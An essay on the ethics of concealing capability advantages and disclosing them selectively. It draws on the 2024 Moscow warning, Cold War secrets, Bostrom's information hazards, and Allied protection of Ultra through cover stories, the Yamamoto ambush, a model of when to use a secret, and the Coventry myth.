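# Keeping a Capability Advantage Secret and the Ethics of Selective Disclosure

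## What can be concealed, and from whom

A capability advantage is something one party can do that its rivals cannot yet do, or do not know to be possible. States have held such advantages in codebreaking and weapons, and companies hold them in software and artificial intelligence. The holder has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. Selective disclosure means telling some audiences and not others, or revealing part of the knowledge, such as a result without its method. Military strategists also use the term. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the B-1, F-117 and B-2 aircraft to show how a government can reveal new weapons in a way that helps it against its rivals. The ethical questions arise because keeping information from a rival also keeps it from other people, some of whom may be harmed because they lack it.

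The choice is hardest when a party learns something that would save lives now, but acting on it would show an enemy how it found out. In early March 2024 American intelligence agencies believed that the Islamic State was about to attack a crowd in Moscow. A warning would help the Russian police, but it would also give a hostile state's security service a clue to American surveillance or a human source. The United States warned Russia anyway, and on 6 March its officials named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of the city, as a potential target, The Washington Post reported that April. On 19 March President Vladimir Putin publicly called the American warnings "outright blackmail". Three days later gunmen attacked the hall and killed 150 people, according to Mediapool's *Руски съд наложи доживотни присъди на 15 от 19 обвиняеми за нападението* (2026), a Bulgarian report on the trial.

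Intelligence Community Directive 191, which Director of National Intelligence James Clapper issued in July 2015, requires American intelligence agencies with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting that person. The duty covers foreigners. Officials may waive it where a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). The agencies seem to have adopted the duty themselves, without a statute or court ruling forcing them to. The rule leaves the conflict between warning victims and protecting sources largely unresolved, since somebody still has to judge how much danger to a source is undue. Limiting the use of intelligence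 so that the enemy does not learn its origin is called source protection. The Allies practised it in the Second World War with Ultra, their intelligence from broken Axis ciphers.

### Existence, strength, method and use

A party can hide that a capability exists, how strong it is, how it works, or that it is in use. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives Cold War examples that help distinguish these.

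East German intelligence sources described Canopy Wing, an American electronic-warfare programme of the early 1980s meant to disrupt Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily once they suspected them, so the United States had reason to hide the programme's existence. By contrast, the Soviets must have expected the United States to track their submarines in the 1960s. The United States had to hide how well it could do so, because the Soviets would build quieter submarines if they knew. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, the Soviets reacted as the Americans had feared, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

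The Americans apparently hid only the method behind their stealth aircraft. In the 1980s they let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false technical information about how it worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it. The use of a capability can also be concealed, since a rival may know that the capability exists without knowing that someone is currently using it against him. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Radio interception was already well known, but the release revealed that the Americans had been listening to these particular conversations.

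In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long explain why the intercepts were published and Canopy Wing was concealed by considering how unusual each capability was and how easily the adversary could counter it. New codes and procedures would have cost the Soviet air-defence forces a great deal, and a sluggish bureaucracy would have resisted them. A government that hides everything also forgoes deterrence, since a weapon can't deter adversaries who don't know about it, and a bare claim to possess one tends to meet disbelief. Green and Long therefore expect states to reveal a secret capability more often when they could replace it and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. This is sound advice about rivals, but it doesn't address others who might have a claim to know.

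### When true information does harm

Admitting that a capability exists is useful to a rival, even if how it works stays hidden. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Some hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others lie in a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that something is possible can also make others more likely to try it and succeed. Even published facts can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them, because an adversary with countless ways of doing harm has to search for the effective ones, and publicly discussing one's own worst vulnerability shortens that search.

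Trying to hide an idea can draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom also questions the value of getting further ahead. Suppose a country already has far better weapons than its enemies and cannot keep secret more than about one generation of technology beyond theirs. Inventing new generations faster will then not widen the lead, and will only bring both sides more quickly to weapons that make war more destructive. If that is right, part of the question about concealment already arises when the leading country decides whether to develop the capability.

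People who call something an information hazard sometimes forget that they have only identified a risk and must still make the case for withholding the information. Bostrom catalogues the ways in which true information can hurt, but expressly leaves aside how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing. The same fact may also endanger one person and protect another, so much depends on who learns it. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, for example, that is a hazard only from the criminal's point of view.

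### Four audiences

The audiences that matter most are rivals, people exposed to harm, the general public, and regulators, meaning any body with authority to check what the holder is doing. Suppose an engineering firm finds that a cheap transmitter opens another company's popular electronic door lock. The firm should keep the method from burglars, who are the rivals here, for as long as possible. The locks' owners need to know today that they should fit a bolt, but they don't need the details. The public has an interest in knowing that such locks can fail and whether the maker is repairing them. A safety regulator needs to know everything, including the method, to test whether the firm is right and whether the repair works.

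These audiences can overlap. Some burglars own locks, and a warning to a million owners is effectively public. The firm might reasonably tell the lock's maker first and the owners once a repair exists, as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws. In Moscow, the Russian security service was both a rival of the United States and the protector of the people at risk. It received the name of the hall, while the American embassy's public notice of 7 March mentioned only "large gatherings in Moscow, to include concerts" and advised US citizens to stay away from them for 48 hours.

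In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) argues that a state's own citizens, in whose name and with whose taxes the government acts, often have a stronger claim to secret information than the foreigners whom the secret targets, even if the foreigners stand to suffer more. Pozen also proposes measuring a secret's depth by how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials conceals even its existence. It is shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding something and can make some estimate of what it is.

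Pozen's point about what sorts of people know a secret explains why regulators deserve separate treatment. Suppose the CIA is plotting to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, none of them is likely to object. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, are also told, the plot may well be abandoned, even though the number of people who know has hardly changed. But the lawyers have to be told before the killing, while they can still influence the decision.

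How much the public knew about a secret depends on how broadly the secret is described, so it is easy to overstate. Americans during the Second World War surely expected their government to be developing weapons, but hardly any of them could have expected a nuclear one. Public rules about what officials may classify, an instance of what theorists call second-order publicity, help only to the extent that they give people some notice of what the rules will cover.

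### Silence, partial disclosure and deception

A party that wants to keep something back can say nothing, tell part of the truth, or try to make others believe something false. Most people judge these differently. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon distinguishes secrecy from deception by intention. A person keeps a secret by withholding information they believe is relevant to the exchange, and deceives by intending the other person to believe something false. The Russians who received the American warning knew they hadn't been told its source, so this was partial disclosure without deception. In 1995 a CIA team in northern Iraq went to warn an American missionary that Iranian Revolutionary Guards had marked him for death, and introduced themselves by saying "We're from the State Department." The warning was true, but the team lied about who they were, presumably to protect the mission. Such a false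 but believable explanation is called cover.

Partial disclosure can be deceptive even when every statement in it is true. A company that publishes nine reassuring test results and omits the tenth is deceiving its readers if it intends them to draw the wrong conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Mahon quotes, holds that withholding information can also amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. On this view, withholding a fact from a regulator who is owed a report can be deception, even if withholding the same fact from a rival is not.

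In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok presumes in favour of neither secrecy nor openness. Bok does presume against lying, and explains the difference: "Whereas every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not." Kirkus Reviews quotes Bok as refusing any single test because secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice". People need some control over both concealment and revelation to protect their identity, plans, actions and property, a list that Lee reproduces from the book in *Bok*. It seems to follow that someone who wants to publish a dangerous fact owes reasons just as much as someone who wants to hide it. But Bok's defence of secrecy starts from the autonomy of human beings and applies only partly to institutions, since a company has plans and property to protect but, unlike a person, no sanity.

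Mahon thinks Bok is too lenient about secrets. Mahon argues that if I keep from you something relevant that I would want you to tell me if our places were reversed, I treat you as less deserving of information than I am, simply because I am me. So every secret needs some justification, even if a weaker one than a lie needs. On this view, even surprise parties, secret ballots and anonymous peer review are innocent because good justifications exist, and someone must still be able to give them. The argument is persuasive about friends chatting at a conference, Mahon's own example, and less so about states at war, where neither side relies on the other for help. But a government's relation to its citizens is something like the one between those friends, and perhaps so is a company's relation to the people its product endangers. It seems fair to expect governments and companies to justify keeping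 secrets from these people, whichever philosopher is right about secrets in general.

### The cases and the questions

The evidence comes from ten cases between 1940 and 2026. Four are from the Second World War, two concern American agencies' knowledge of weaknesses in encryption and software, and four concern companies that build AI. In each, somebody held a capability advantage, or knew how large one was, and made a documented choice about disclosure. Several cases involve ciphers, which are methods of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. One involves a software exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers never intended. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and an evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.

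This selection is unavoidably biased because it cannot include perfectly kept secrets. VOA's *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024) makes the same point about the duty to warn, since outsiders cannot know which threats American agencies let unfold without warning anyone. The AI cases are also recent, and some of their secrets are still being kept.

Each case raises five questions: what the party concealed, from whom, who decided, how long the secret held, and who was harmed. The first four have fairly short answers for the Moscow warning. American officials, acting under a directive from their own intelligence chief, hid the source from everyone and the name of the hall from the public. The name came out within a month, but the source is still secret.

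It is harder to determine how much harm came from not publishing the venue's name. The warning to Russia had the right venue but suggested an attack within days, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*. Some of the information reached the hall's staff. A fifteen-year-old who worked in the coat check recalled that managers had told them about a possible attack and where to lead people. The audience on 22 March had at most the embassy's vague notice, which covered 48 hours and had long expired. Nobody can say whether publishing the name would have kept them at home or merely sent the gunmen to another hall.

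## How the Allies used Ultra without revealing it

Ultra came only from the more important Axis ciphers, and most of it was produced at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London that was the wartime home of the Government Code and Cypher School. The best-known source was Enigma, a German cipher machine whose turning rotors replaced each letter of a message with another and changed the replacement at every keystroke. Sender and receiver had to use the same machine settings, called the key, which changed every day at midnight and differed between services. In his talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993), Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, counts about fifty Enigma keys in use at one time.

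Bletchley had to break Enigma again every day. Electro-mechanical machines called bombes searched through the possible settings. The codebreakers first broke the German air force's keys by exploiting its operators' carelessness, but needed captured material before they could start on the naval and army keys.

At the end of January 1942 the German navy introduced a new key for its Atlantic U-boats and gave them a machine that used four rotors at once instead of three. The change stopped Bletchley from reading the U-boats' signals from February to December, though the Germans did not know this. In the second half of 1941 the Admiralty had used decrypts to steer convoys around the U-boats, and monthly losses had fallen from 282,000 tons of shipping to 120,000. Hinsley's earlier lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), estimates that 350 ships were saved. During the blackout,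 a group of only six U-boats intercepted five of six westbound convoys in May and June 1942, according to Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*. If the Germans had learned that the Allies were reading Enigma, they could have made similar changes for every service, which Hinsley thought would have been difficult but possible.

Historians disagree about how much Ultra helped the Allies. Hinsley believed it shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably four. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking whom Deutsch quotes, thought the Allies would have won even if they had had the worst intelligence and the Germans had had the best. Hinsley also thought the Allies would have won without Ultra, but later and with much more bloodshed.

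### Few recipients

On 17 May 1943 the US War Department (1943) and the Government Code and Cypher School agreed to share their work on Axis military ciphers, and the Americans accepted the British rules for protecting that work. According to the rules, if the enemy suspected the source because of a captured document, a prisoner's remark or an ill-considered attack, it "would probably forever be lost to our cause". Because the loss would affect every front, it made sense not to let each general decide how careful to be. A general in Tunisia who used a decrypt carelessly, for example, might win a local battle but leave the Atlantic convoys without protection.

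The agreement limited distribution to people who needed the intelligence for their duties. In the field this normally meant the commander of an army or air force, a personal representative, and the senior intelligence and operations officers. They had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it and could not take it outside their headquarters. Only the commander-in-chief's headquarters could keep records. Americans who learned in Britain to break German ciphers were to stay there unless there were very urgent reasons to move them, presumably so that the Germans could not capture anyone who knew the methods.

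Ultra reached the generals through Special Liaison Units, which were under British control and received it at each headquarters in their own ciphers, outside the army's ordinary signals system. In *Letter from G.C. Marshall to General Eisenhower, March 15, 1944*, Marshall (1944), the US Army's chief of staff, set out how American field commands in Europe would receive Ultra. He attached at least one specially trained American officer to each command to explain the intelligence, combine it with information from other sources and advise on using it "in such fashion that the security of the source is not endangered". The copy in Eisenhower's presidential library still has small redactions.

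After the war the US Army collected these officers' experiences in a report that is now in the NSA's records. About 28 of them served in Europe. Most had been lawyers in civilian life, and some worked under invented titles such as "Russian Liaison". Their hardest task was to stop generals from acting on Ultra without cover. Commanders, who were responsible for winning or losing battles, found the temptation "well-nigh irresistible at times", and daily reminders did not always help. One officer hung a poster in the Ultra room that summed up the regulations in five simple rules. Because the officers were not on the general's own staff, they could more easily correct people who outranked them.

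### No action without cover

A commander who wanted to act on Ultra had to rewrite it as an ordinary order, leaving out the precise time and place of the enemy's plans. Pilots could be told only details that might have come from another source, such as air reconnaissance. Before attacking a specific target they knew of from Ultra, commanders had to send a reconnaissance mission to look at it. Under the War Department agreement, a brief tactical gain was "not sufficient ground for taking any risk of compromising the source". Taken literally, that would have ruled out most uses of Ultra, because nearly every use carried some risk. In practice, the rules required commanders to make sure that the enemy could explain an attack without suspecting that his ciphers had been broken.

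USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a post-war study for the board that supervised American communications intelligence, describes several other ways to disguise the source. Intelligence officers could attribute a fact to a prisoner, a deserter or a secret agent, real or invented. They could attribute it to a simpler enemy code, whose loss would matter less. They could also put only the conclusion into a general report, where it looked like good guesswork.

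The NSA report gives examples from 1944 and 1945. Early one morning an American air command learned from Ultra that German vehicles had gathered in woods near Marburg. It sent a reconnaissance pilot over an area that included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration, and fighter-bombers already nearby attacked it. By evening they claimed more than 400 vehicles. In March 1945 a decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. Allied planners had known of both factories but had never thought them important. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed them within hours, and bombed at least two similar targets nearby so that the choice of factories would not stand out. Those other sites may have been legitimate targets, but the air force bombed them when it did to mislead the enemy, so some of the harm from protecting Ultra fell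 on the people there.

### Convoys in the Mediterranean

The Allies used this method most systematically against the ships that supplied Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa. From the summer of 1941 Bletchley read an Italian cipher that carried the ships' sailing plans. According to Hinsley, no one could attack a ship until a British aircraft or submarine had sighted it and sent a report that the enemy would intercept. The crews did not know that their commanders had placed them where the ship would pass, so their reports were sincere. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had some 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had 25 submarines and three aircraft.

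The procedure caused delay, and the staff in Cairo still had to choose which ships to attack first. But few ships escaped because of the procedure. According to Hinsley, the British sank 45 per cent of the cargo that sailed in October 1942, just before the battle of Alamein.

A well-known story describes an exception. Five supply ships left Naples at a critical moment, when there was no time to arrange a sighting, and Churchill personally approved an attack based on Ultra alone. All five sank. British intelligence then sent a radio message congratulating an imaginary spy in Naples, using a cipher it expected the Germans to read. In some versions, the Germans read the message and believed it. The story is hard to reconcile with Hinsley's statement that every ship had to be sighted first, and its details may have been embellished over time. The fake message is plausible, though, because the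 British routinely disguised decrypts as reports from invented agents.

### U-boats in the Atlantic

Steering convoys away from U-boats was harder to disguise than sinking ships. As the number of U-boats at sea rose, they saw fewer convoys, and aircraft sightings could not explain this. The British therefore spread a rumour about radar by telling their pilots to describe, if captured, a device that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away, and by letting German prisoners write home from the camps.

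By 1943 the British and American navies disagreed about how much to risk revealing Ultra. U-boats could stay at sea longer by taking fuel from tanker submarines at remote meeting points, which their headquarters arranged by radio. The US Navy wanted to attack there because sinking the tankers would shorten the range of the whole fleet. The British Admiralty feared that repeated attacks in empty parts of the ocean would make the Germans suspect that their messages were being read. Britain also depended on the convoys for essential imports and had been unable to read U-boat messages for most of 1942, so it had more to lose if the Germans changed their key again.

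The Americans went ahead. Hinsley counts the attacks on refuelling points among the operations that crippled the U-boat force that summer. Instead of the decrypts, American commanders at sea received estimates of U-boat positions that supposedly came from direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signals from several places. USCIB found that this cover held and that the Germans believed the Allies had a new long-range detector. The British fear was still reasonable, because the Americans could not have known beforehand that the Germans would explain their losses this way.

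### The decision to kill Yamamoto

On 14 April 1943 American naval codebreakers read the itinerary for a visit by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, to bases in the Solomon Islands. It included the times, places and number of aircraft, according to Station HYPO's *Admiral Yamomoto Shoot Down Memo from ADM Wenger* (2026). American fighters on Guadalcanal could just reach the route. But if they appeared hundreds of miles from base at the moment Yamamoto arrived, the Japanese might well guess that the Americans had broken their code.

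Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, discussed with the intelligence officer Edwin Layton whether to attack Yamamoto's aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Nimitz worried that the Japanese might change their codes just as decrypts were starting to help American submarines find Japanese shipping, and that a more capable admiral might replace Yamamoto. Layton had known Yamamoto before the war and thought no other Japanese admiral had comparable stature or originality, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Vengeance*. Nimitz decided that the risk was worth taking. He and Layton also invented a cover story, according to HistoryNet, that the information had come from Australian coastwatchers, who reported by radio from the islands. American fighters shot down Yamamoto's aircraft on 18 April.

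It is unclear how high the decision went. Layton believed that Nimitz made it alone. President Roosevelt may have told Navy Secretary Frank Knox to "get Yamamoto", but Station HYPO notes that there is no official record of such an order and that Knox essentially left the matter to Nimitz. If so, a fleet commander with four days to decide risked a source on which the Pacific war depended.

The Americans recorded the ambush that killed Admiral Yamamoto as a routine air clash. Japan hid his death for a month, and the American public learned of it only when Japan announced it, according to the South Pacific WWII Museum. The cover apparently worked. The N.Z. Press Association's *Yamamoto's End* cites New York dispatches of 10 September 1945, a week after Japan signed the surrender, which reported that Americans had broken the code and known the admiral's route. Ultra's European side stayed secret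 until the 1970s.

### Restraint and legend

The documents mostly show that Allied commanders protected Ultra by waiting for cover, disguising what they were doing, or attacking some targets before others. Many people believe instead that Allied leaders regularly let their own side suffer to protect it, and the usual example is the bombing of Coventry in 1940. None of the ten typical cases in the NSA report involves an attack that a commander gave up to preserve secrecy. But the list was meant to illustrate how commanders used Ultra, so it was unlikely to include the times when they did not.

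Crete is the best candidate for a battle lost through caution about revealing Ultra. In May 1941 Bletchley gave Bernard Freyberg, the general defending the island, full details of the coming German airborne attack. The Germans still took Crete, with very heavy losses. Freyberg's son later maintained that the general had wanted to strengthen the defence of the vital airfield at Maleme, but was forbidden to act on Ultra without a second source. Other historians think that Freyberg misread the decrypts and worried too much about a landing from the sea.

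People at Bletchley felt strongly at the time that commanders had wasted their work, for the first time in the war. Hinsley, who was one of them, said in 1993 that they may have been wrong. The surviving rules date from 1943 and do not settle what Freyberg was told in 1941. They required commanders to make sure that the enemy could not trace an action to Ultra, which is less strict than forbidding action. A defender could also find other reasons for guarding an airfield against paratroops. But a frightened or very obedient commander might have read such a rule more strictly than intended, and nobody could have corrected the mistake without discussing Ultra.

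### Why the Germans cleared Enigma

The Germans sometimes suspected that their ciphers had been broken. In September 1941 a British submarine appeared in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where U-boats had arranged to meet. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, asked for a review, and the navy's signals experts declared Enigma safe. Hinsley describes a similar enquiry into the Atlantic losses. The cipher specialists insisted that Enigma could not be at fault, so the others blamed the miraculous radar they had heard about. The Italians also warned the Germans that the Allies behaved as if they were reading German messages, but the Germans dismissed the warning.

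The German experts who reviewed Enigma's security knew that an enemy could break it in theory, but thought this would take an impractical amount of effort. They also expected the Allies to capture machines and keys occasionally, and to read a few messages for a short while as a result. They were nearly right, but they failed to imagine an organisation of about 7,000 people with purpose-built machines, which could turn a temporary success into a daily one. The specialists who had vouched for Enigma were also judging whether it had failed, and the Allies kept supplying them with other explanations.

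The British navy made the same mistake. For years it ignored mounting signs that the Germans were reading some of its ciphers, including those for convoys. Then U-boat headquarters carelessly sent a signal that showed its information came from decrypted British messages. Bletchley read the signal, and the navy replaced its ciphers. Ultra's guardians were trying to prevent this kind of slip on the Allied side. Deutsch thinks that by the time the ciphers changed, the German navy had neglected its other sources, and that this contributed to its heavy U-boat losses in May 1943.

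### The cost of leaving people uninformed

Secrecy also kept some Allied officials from using Ultra. Early in the war the British disguised decrypts as reports from secret agents, and some officials ignored accurate intelligence because they distrusted the supposed source. According to USCIB's summary, John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later sorted the readers into those who knew the truth, those who guessed it, and those who threw the reports away as "the worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels".

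Before Pearl Harbor, American officials guarded their decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages, known as Magic, just as closely. A congressional investigation later found that they had treated the broken codes "as of more importance than the information obtained from decoded traffic". As a result, many policymakers in Washington did not know the most relevant information about Japan. The investigators thought careful paraphrasing would have protected the source well enough.

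In Normandy, an American air unit nearly wasted a raid because its intelligence officer did not receive Ultra. A captured pilot said his squadron flew from near a town called Essay, but the officer had heard only of an airfield at Lessay and recommended bombing that. The raid was stopped only because the report happened to reach an Ultra officer at the next headquarters up, who knew from decrypts that the Germans had ploughed up Lessay and had fighters at Essay. He sent a reconnaissance flight, and the next day Allied aircraft attacked the right airfields.

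The Allies also kept some security rules after the need for them had largely passed. In North Africa, where the Germans might overrun a headquarters, army commands had received Ultra in a laborious hand cipher so that there was no cipher machine to capture. Commands in western Europe still used the hand cipher, although a headquarters there was much less likely to be overrun. A machine station could handle at least three times as much traffic, so the armies that most needed fast intelligence received it by the slower method.

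Keeping Ultra secret from allies was also a problem. French units fought under American command without knowing it existed. When the French urgently needed information from Ultra, American officers made up a roughly accurate story from agents' reports and air reconnaissance. French officers protested for about six months that American estimates of the German forces facing them were far too low before they began to trust the estimates.

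The British told the Soviet Union that the intelligence they shared came from senior German officers by way of Switzerland. Hinsley says they were afraid to share more because the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers and might find Ultra intelligence in them. Churchill was more willing to take this risk than the intelligence authorities were. Meanwhile, a Soviet agent at Bletchley was handing over decrypts, so for a time the cover story deceived almost none of the important officials in Moscow.

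USCIB concluded that the later wartime rules had protected the source while allowing the fullest possible use of it. This is probably too generous, since American intelligence was judging rules it had helped to run. But the rules did improve. By 1944, trained officers at each headquarters were quietly removing errors from reports for other staff, so even people who had never heard of Ultra benefited from it.

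### When to use a secret that use may destroy

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a mathematical model of the choice that Nimitz faced. They wrote about when to use secret ways into an enemy's computers, which they compare to deciding when to use a double agent, but the model applies to any capability advantage that might be lost once it is used.

In each period, say a year, the holder knows how much is at stake now, *s*, but only the odds of various stakes later. *P* is the chance that the secret will still work next period if the holder doesn't use it, and *S* is the chance if the holder does. A discount factor, *w*, makes a gain next period worth slightly less than the same gain now. *V* is the value of having the secret at the start of a period, before the holder knows what is at stake.

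Someone who acts now gains *s* and keeps a future worth *wSV*. Someone who waits keeps a future worth *wPV*. It follows that the holder should act when

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the threshold *T*, the expected loss from acting. It equals the extra risk of losing the secret multiplied by what the secret would be worth next period.

The value of the secret depends on how well the holder chooses, so *V* and *T* must be solved together. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Waiting is always worth *wPV*, and whenever the stake *s* exceeds *T*, the holder can do better by *s* − *T*. Averaged over all stakes, this extra gain is (1 − *T*)²/2, so *V* = *wPV* + (1 − *T*)²/2.

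Let *w* be 0.95 and *S* be 0.5. If an unused secret has a 95 per cent chance of surviving (*P* = 0.95), *V* is about 1.21 and the threshold is about 0.52, so the holder should let roughly half of all opportunities pass. If the chance is only 70 per cent, the threshold drops to about 0.19, and the holder should act about four times in five. The second holder has the same opportunities but gives up less by using the secret, because it will probably be lost soon anyway. If *P* falls to 0.5, using the secret adds no risk, so any gain is worth taking.

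Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. The number rolled is the stake, *w* is 0.9, and using the secret halves its chance of surviving. If an unused secret has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, the holder should use it on any roll. If it is certain to survive, the holder should wait for a four or higher.

British use of captured Enigma settings in the summer of 1941 fits the model fairly well. The settings were due to run out in August, and the British used them at once. Within weeks, according to Deutsch, they had destroyed the network of surface ships that supplied German vessels at sea. But the attacks also endangered a secret with a much higher *P*, Bletchley's longer-lasting ability to break new keys. The operation can look prudent or reckless depending on which secret one thinks it put at risk.

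In the model, cover is valuable because it raises *S*, the chance that the secret survives being used. If *P* is 0.95 and cover raises *S* from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.52 to about 0.33, and the value of the secret nearly doubles, to about 2.31. A reconnaissance flight over the Marburg woods took few resources by comparison, and it let the Allies use Ultra for targets that would not otherwise have justified the risk.

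The prospect of a rare but very important event raises the threshold for using secret intelligence beforehand, because the secret is worth saving for that event. The Normandy landings were probably the largest such event for Ultra. Hinsley reports that before the landings the Allies had identified and located the 58 German divisions in the west, with only two errors that mattered in the fighting.

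Axelrod and Iliev think that China used its control of rare earths too early. In September 2010 it stopped exporting these minerals, which electronics makers need, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97 per cent of world exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in production elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again. Other countries had not been hurrying to end their dependence on China, so it could probably have saved the threat for years, until more was at stake.

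Nimitz could not have calculated this precisely, because nobody could tell him how likely the Japanese were to change their code. The model also assumes that the contest goes on indefinitely, but Ultra became less valuable to the Allied armies as Germany's defeat approached, which gave them a reason to use it more freely. The stakes in the model are whatever the holder cares about, so sailors whom nobody warned, or workers at a factory bombed for cover, affect the result only if the holder chooses to count them.

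## Coventry and the ethics of allowing harm to protect a source

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. According to a popular story, Winston Churchill knew from Ultra that the raid was coming but chose not to evacuate the city, because an evacuation might have made the Germans realise that the British were reading Enigma.

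The story goes back to *The Ultra Secret* (1974), a memoir by Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of Ultra to commanders. Writing from memory, without access to the records, he recalled that the name Coventry had appeared in a decrypt at about three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid, and that he had telephoned the news to Downing Street. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, compares this with conflicting accounts in two other books of the 1970s. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had two days' notice, and William Stevenson wrote that a spymaster known as Intrepid advised Churchill to abandon the city. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham, denied that there was any such message, and remembered travelling home that evening still wondering where the bombers would go. A reviewer for the CIA called Winterbotham's book "a prolific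 source of misinformation", partly because of its claims about Japanese codes.

### What the British knew

Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, reconstructed the days before the raid from Air Ministry papers and the diaries and letters of Churchill's staff. By 12 November, decrypts had shown that the German air force was planning a huge operation called Moonlight Sonata, but they did not identify the target. Air Intelligence thought the likely targets were London, the Thames Valley and the coasts of Kent and Essex. A captured pilot had spoken of a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, but the analysts at Bletchley doubted him because newer information pointed to London.

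Then Bletchley was temporarily unable to break the German air force's keys. It issued no Ultra report between the early hours of 13 November and the early hours of 15 November, according to Ghostbombers' *Wednesday 13 November*, part of a website that examines the surviving files. The codebreaker Keith Batey, quoted in The Week's *History detective*, wrote that "to our dismay" they had broken no key for several days before the raid. It is hard to see where Winterbotham's three o'clock decrypt could have come from.

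At 3 a.m. on 14 November the Air Ministry issued orders for a counter-plan, Cold Water, to take effect once it knew the target. Just after midday Churchill came back from Neville Chamberlain's funeral and read a summary that put the target "probably in the vicinity of London", but possibly in Coventry, Birmingham or elsewhere. Later, on his way to Oxfordshire for the weekend, he opened a message from the head of the Secret Intelligence Service and told the driver to turn round, because he would not spend the night peacefully in the country while London was under attack. He sent the Downing Street typists home and two young secretaries to an underground shelter, then waited for the bombers on the Air Ministry roof. Nobody can check exactly what was in the message, because his surviving daily intelligence briefings begin only in March 1941.

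By three o'clock the RAF had identified the target by other means, having found that the radio beams guiding the German bombers crossed over Coventry. According to Ghostbombers, the order to carry out Cold Water came at a quarter past four. British bombers attacked German airfields and about a hundred fighters took off. Coventry already had five times as many anti-aircraft guns per head as London, because Churchill had ordered stronger defences there a week earlier. The raid began soon after seven and lasted eleven hours. Gilbert gives 507 civilians killed and 420 seriously injured, while Adrian Smith's *The bombed city of Coventry as a symbol of national reconstruction* gives 568 killed and 863 seriously hurt.

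It is less clear what anyone did for civilians in the four hours before the first bombs fell. Gilbert writes that Cold Water brought in fire engines and civil defence workers from the surrounding towns. But the Air Ministry's note on the plan, in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"*, lists only military measures, such as jamming the beams and bombing a German city. According to the BBC's *The Coventry Blitz 'conspiracy'*, the playwright Alan Pollock, who dramatised the sacrifice story in *One Night in November*, relies on an RAF report from about three o'clock that day. If that report was about the beams, as seems likely, hiding it would not have protected Enigma.

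Churchill did not sacrifice Coventry, but secrecy between British offices may have done the city some harm. On 11 or 12 November Bletchley had decrypted new beam settings, from which Jones worked out that the Germans were preparing to attack Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. He had not seen the report of what the captured pilot said, according to Ghostbombers, and nobody connected the settings with Moonlight Sonata. Bletchley also wanted the RAF's beam measurements to help it break the beam stations' key, but an RAF officer apparently held them back for fear that outside information would "contaminate" the decrypts. With better sharing, the British might have identified the target days earlier, though that probably wouldn't have stopped the raid, because in 1940 neither guns nor fighters could do much against bombers at night.

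### Why people still believe it

Chris Smith, a historian at Coventry University, told Anglotopia (2025) that the story appeals to British pride. The Soviet Union lost far more people in the war and the United States built far more weapons, but Bletchley was a British achievement, and the story makes its secret seem valuable enough to sacrifice a city for. Winterbotham's account also came first, and after decades of official silence the public had nothing to compare it with. The story caused outrage in Coventry when it first appeared.

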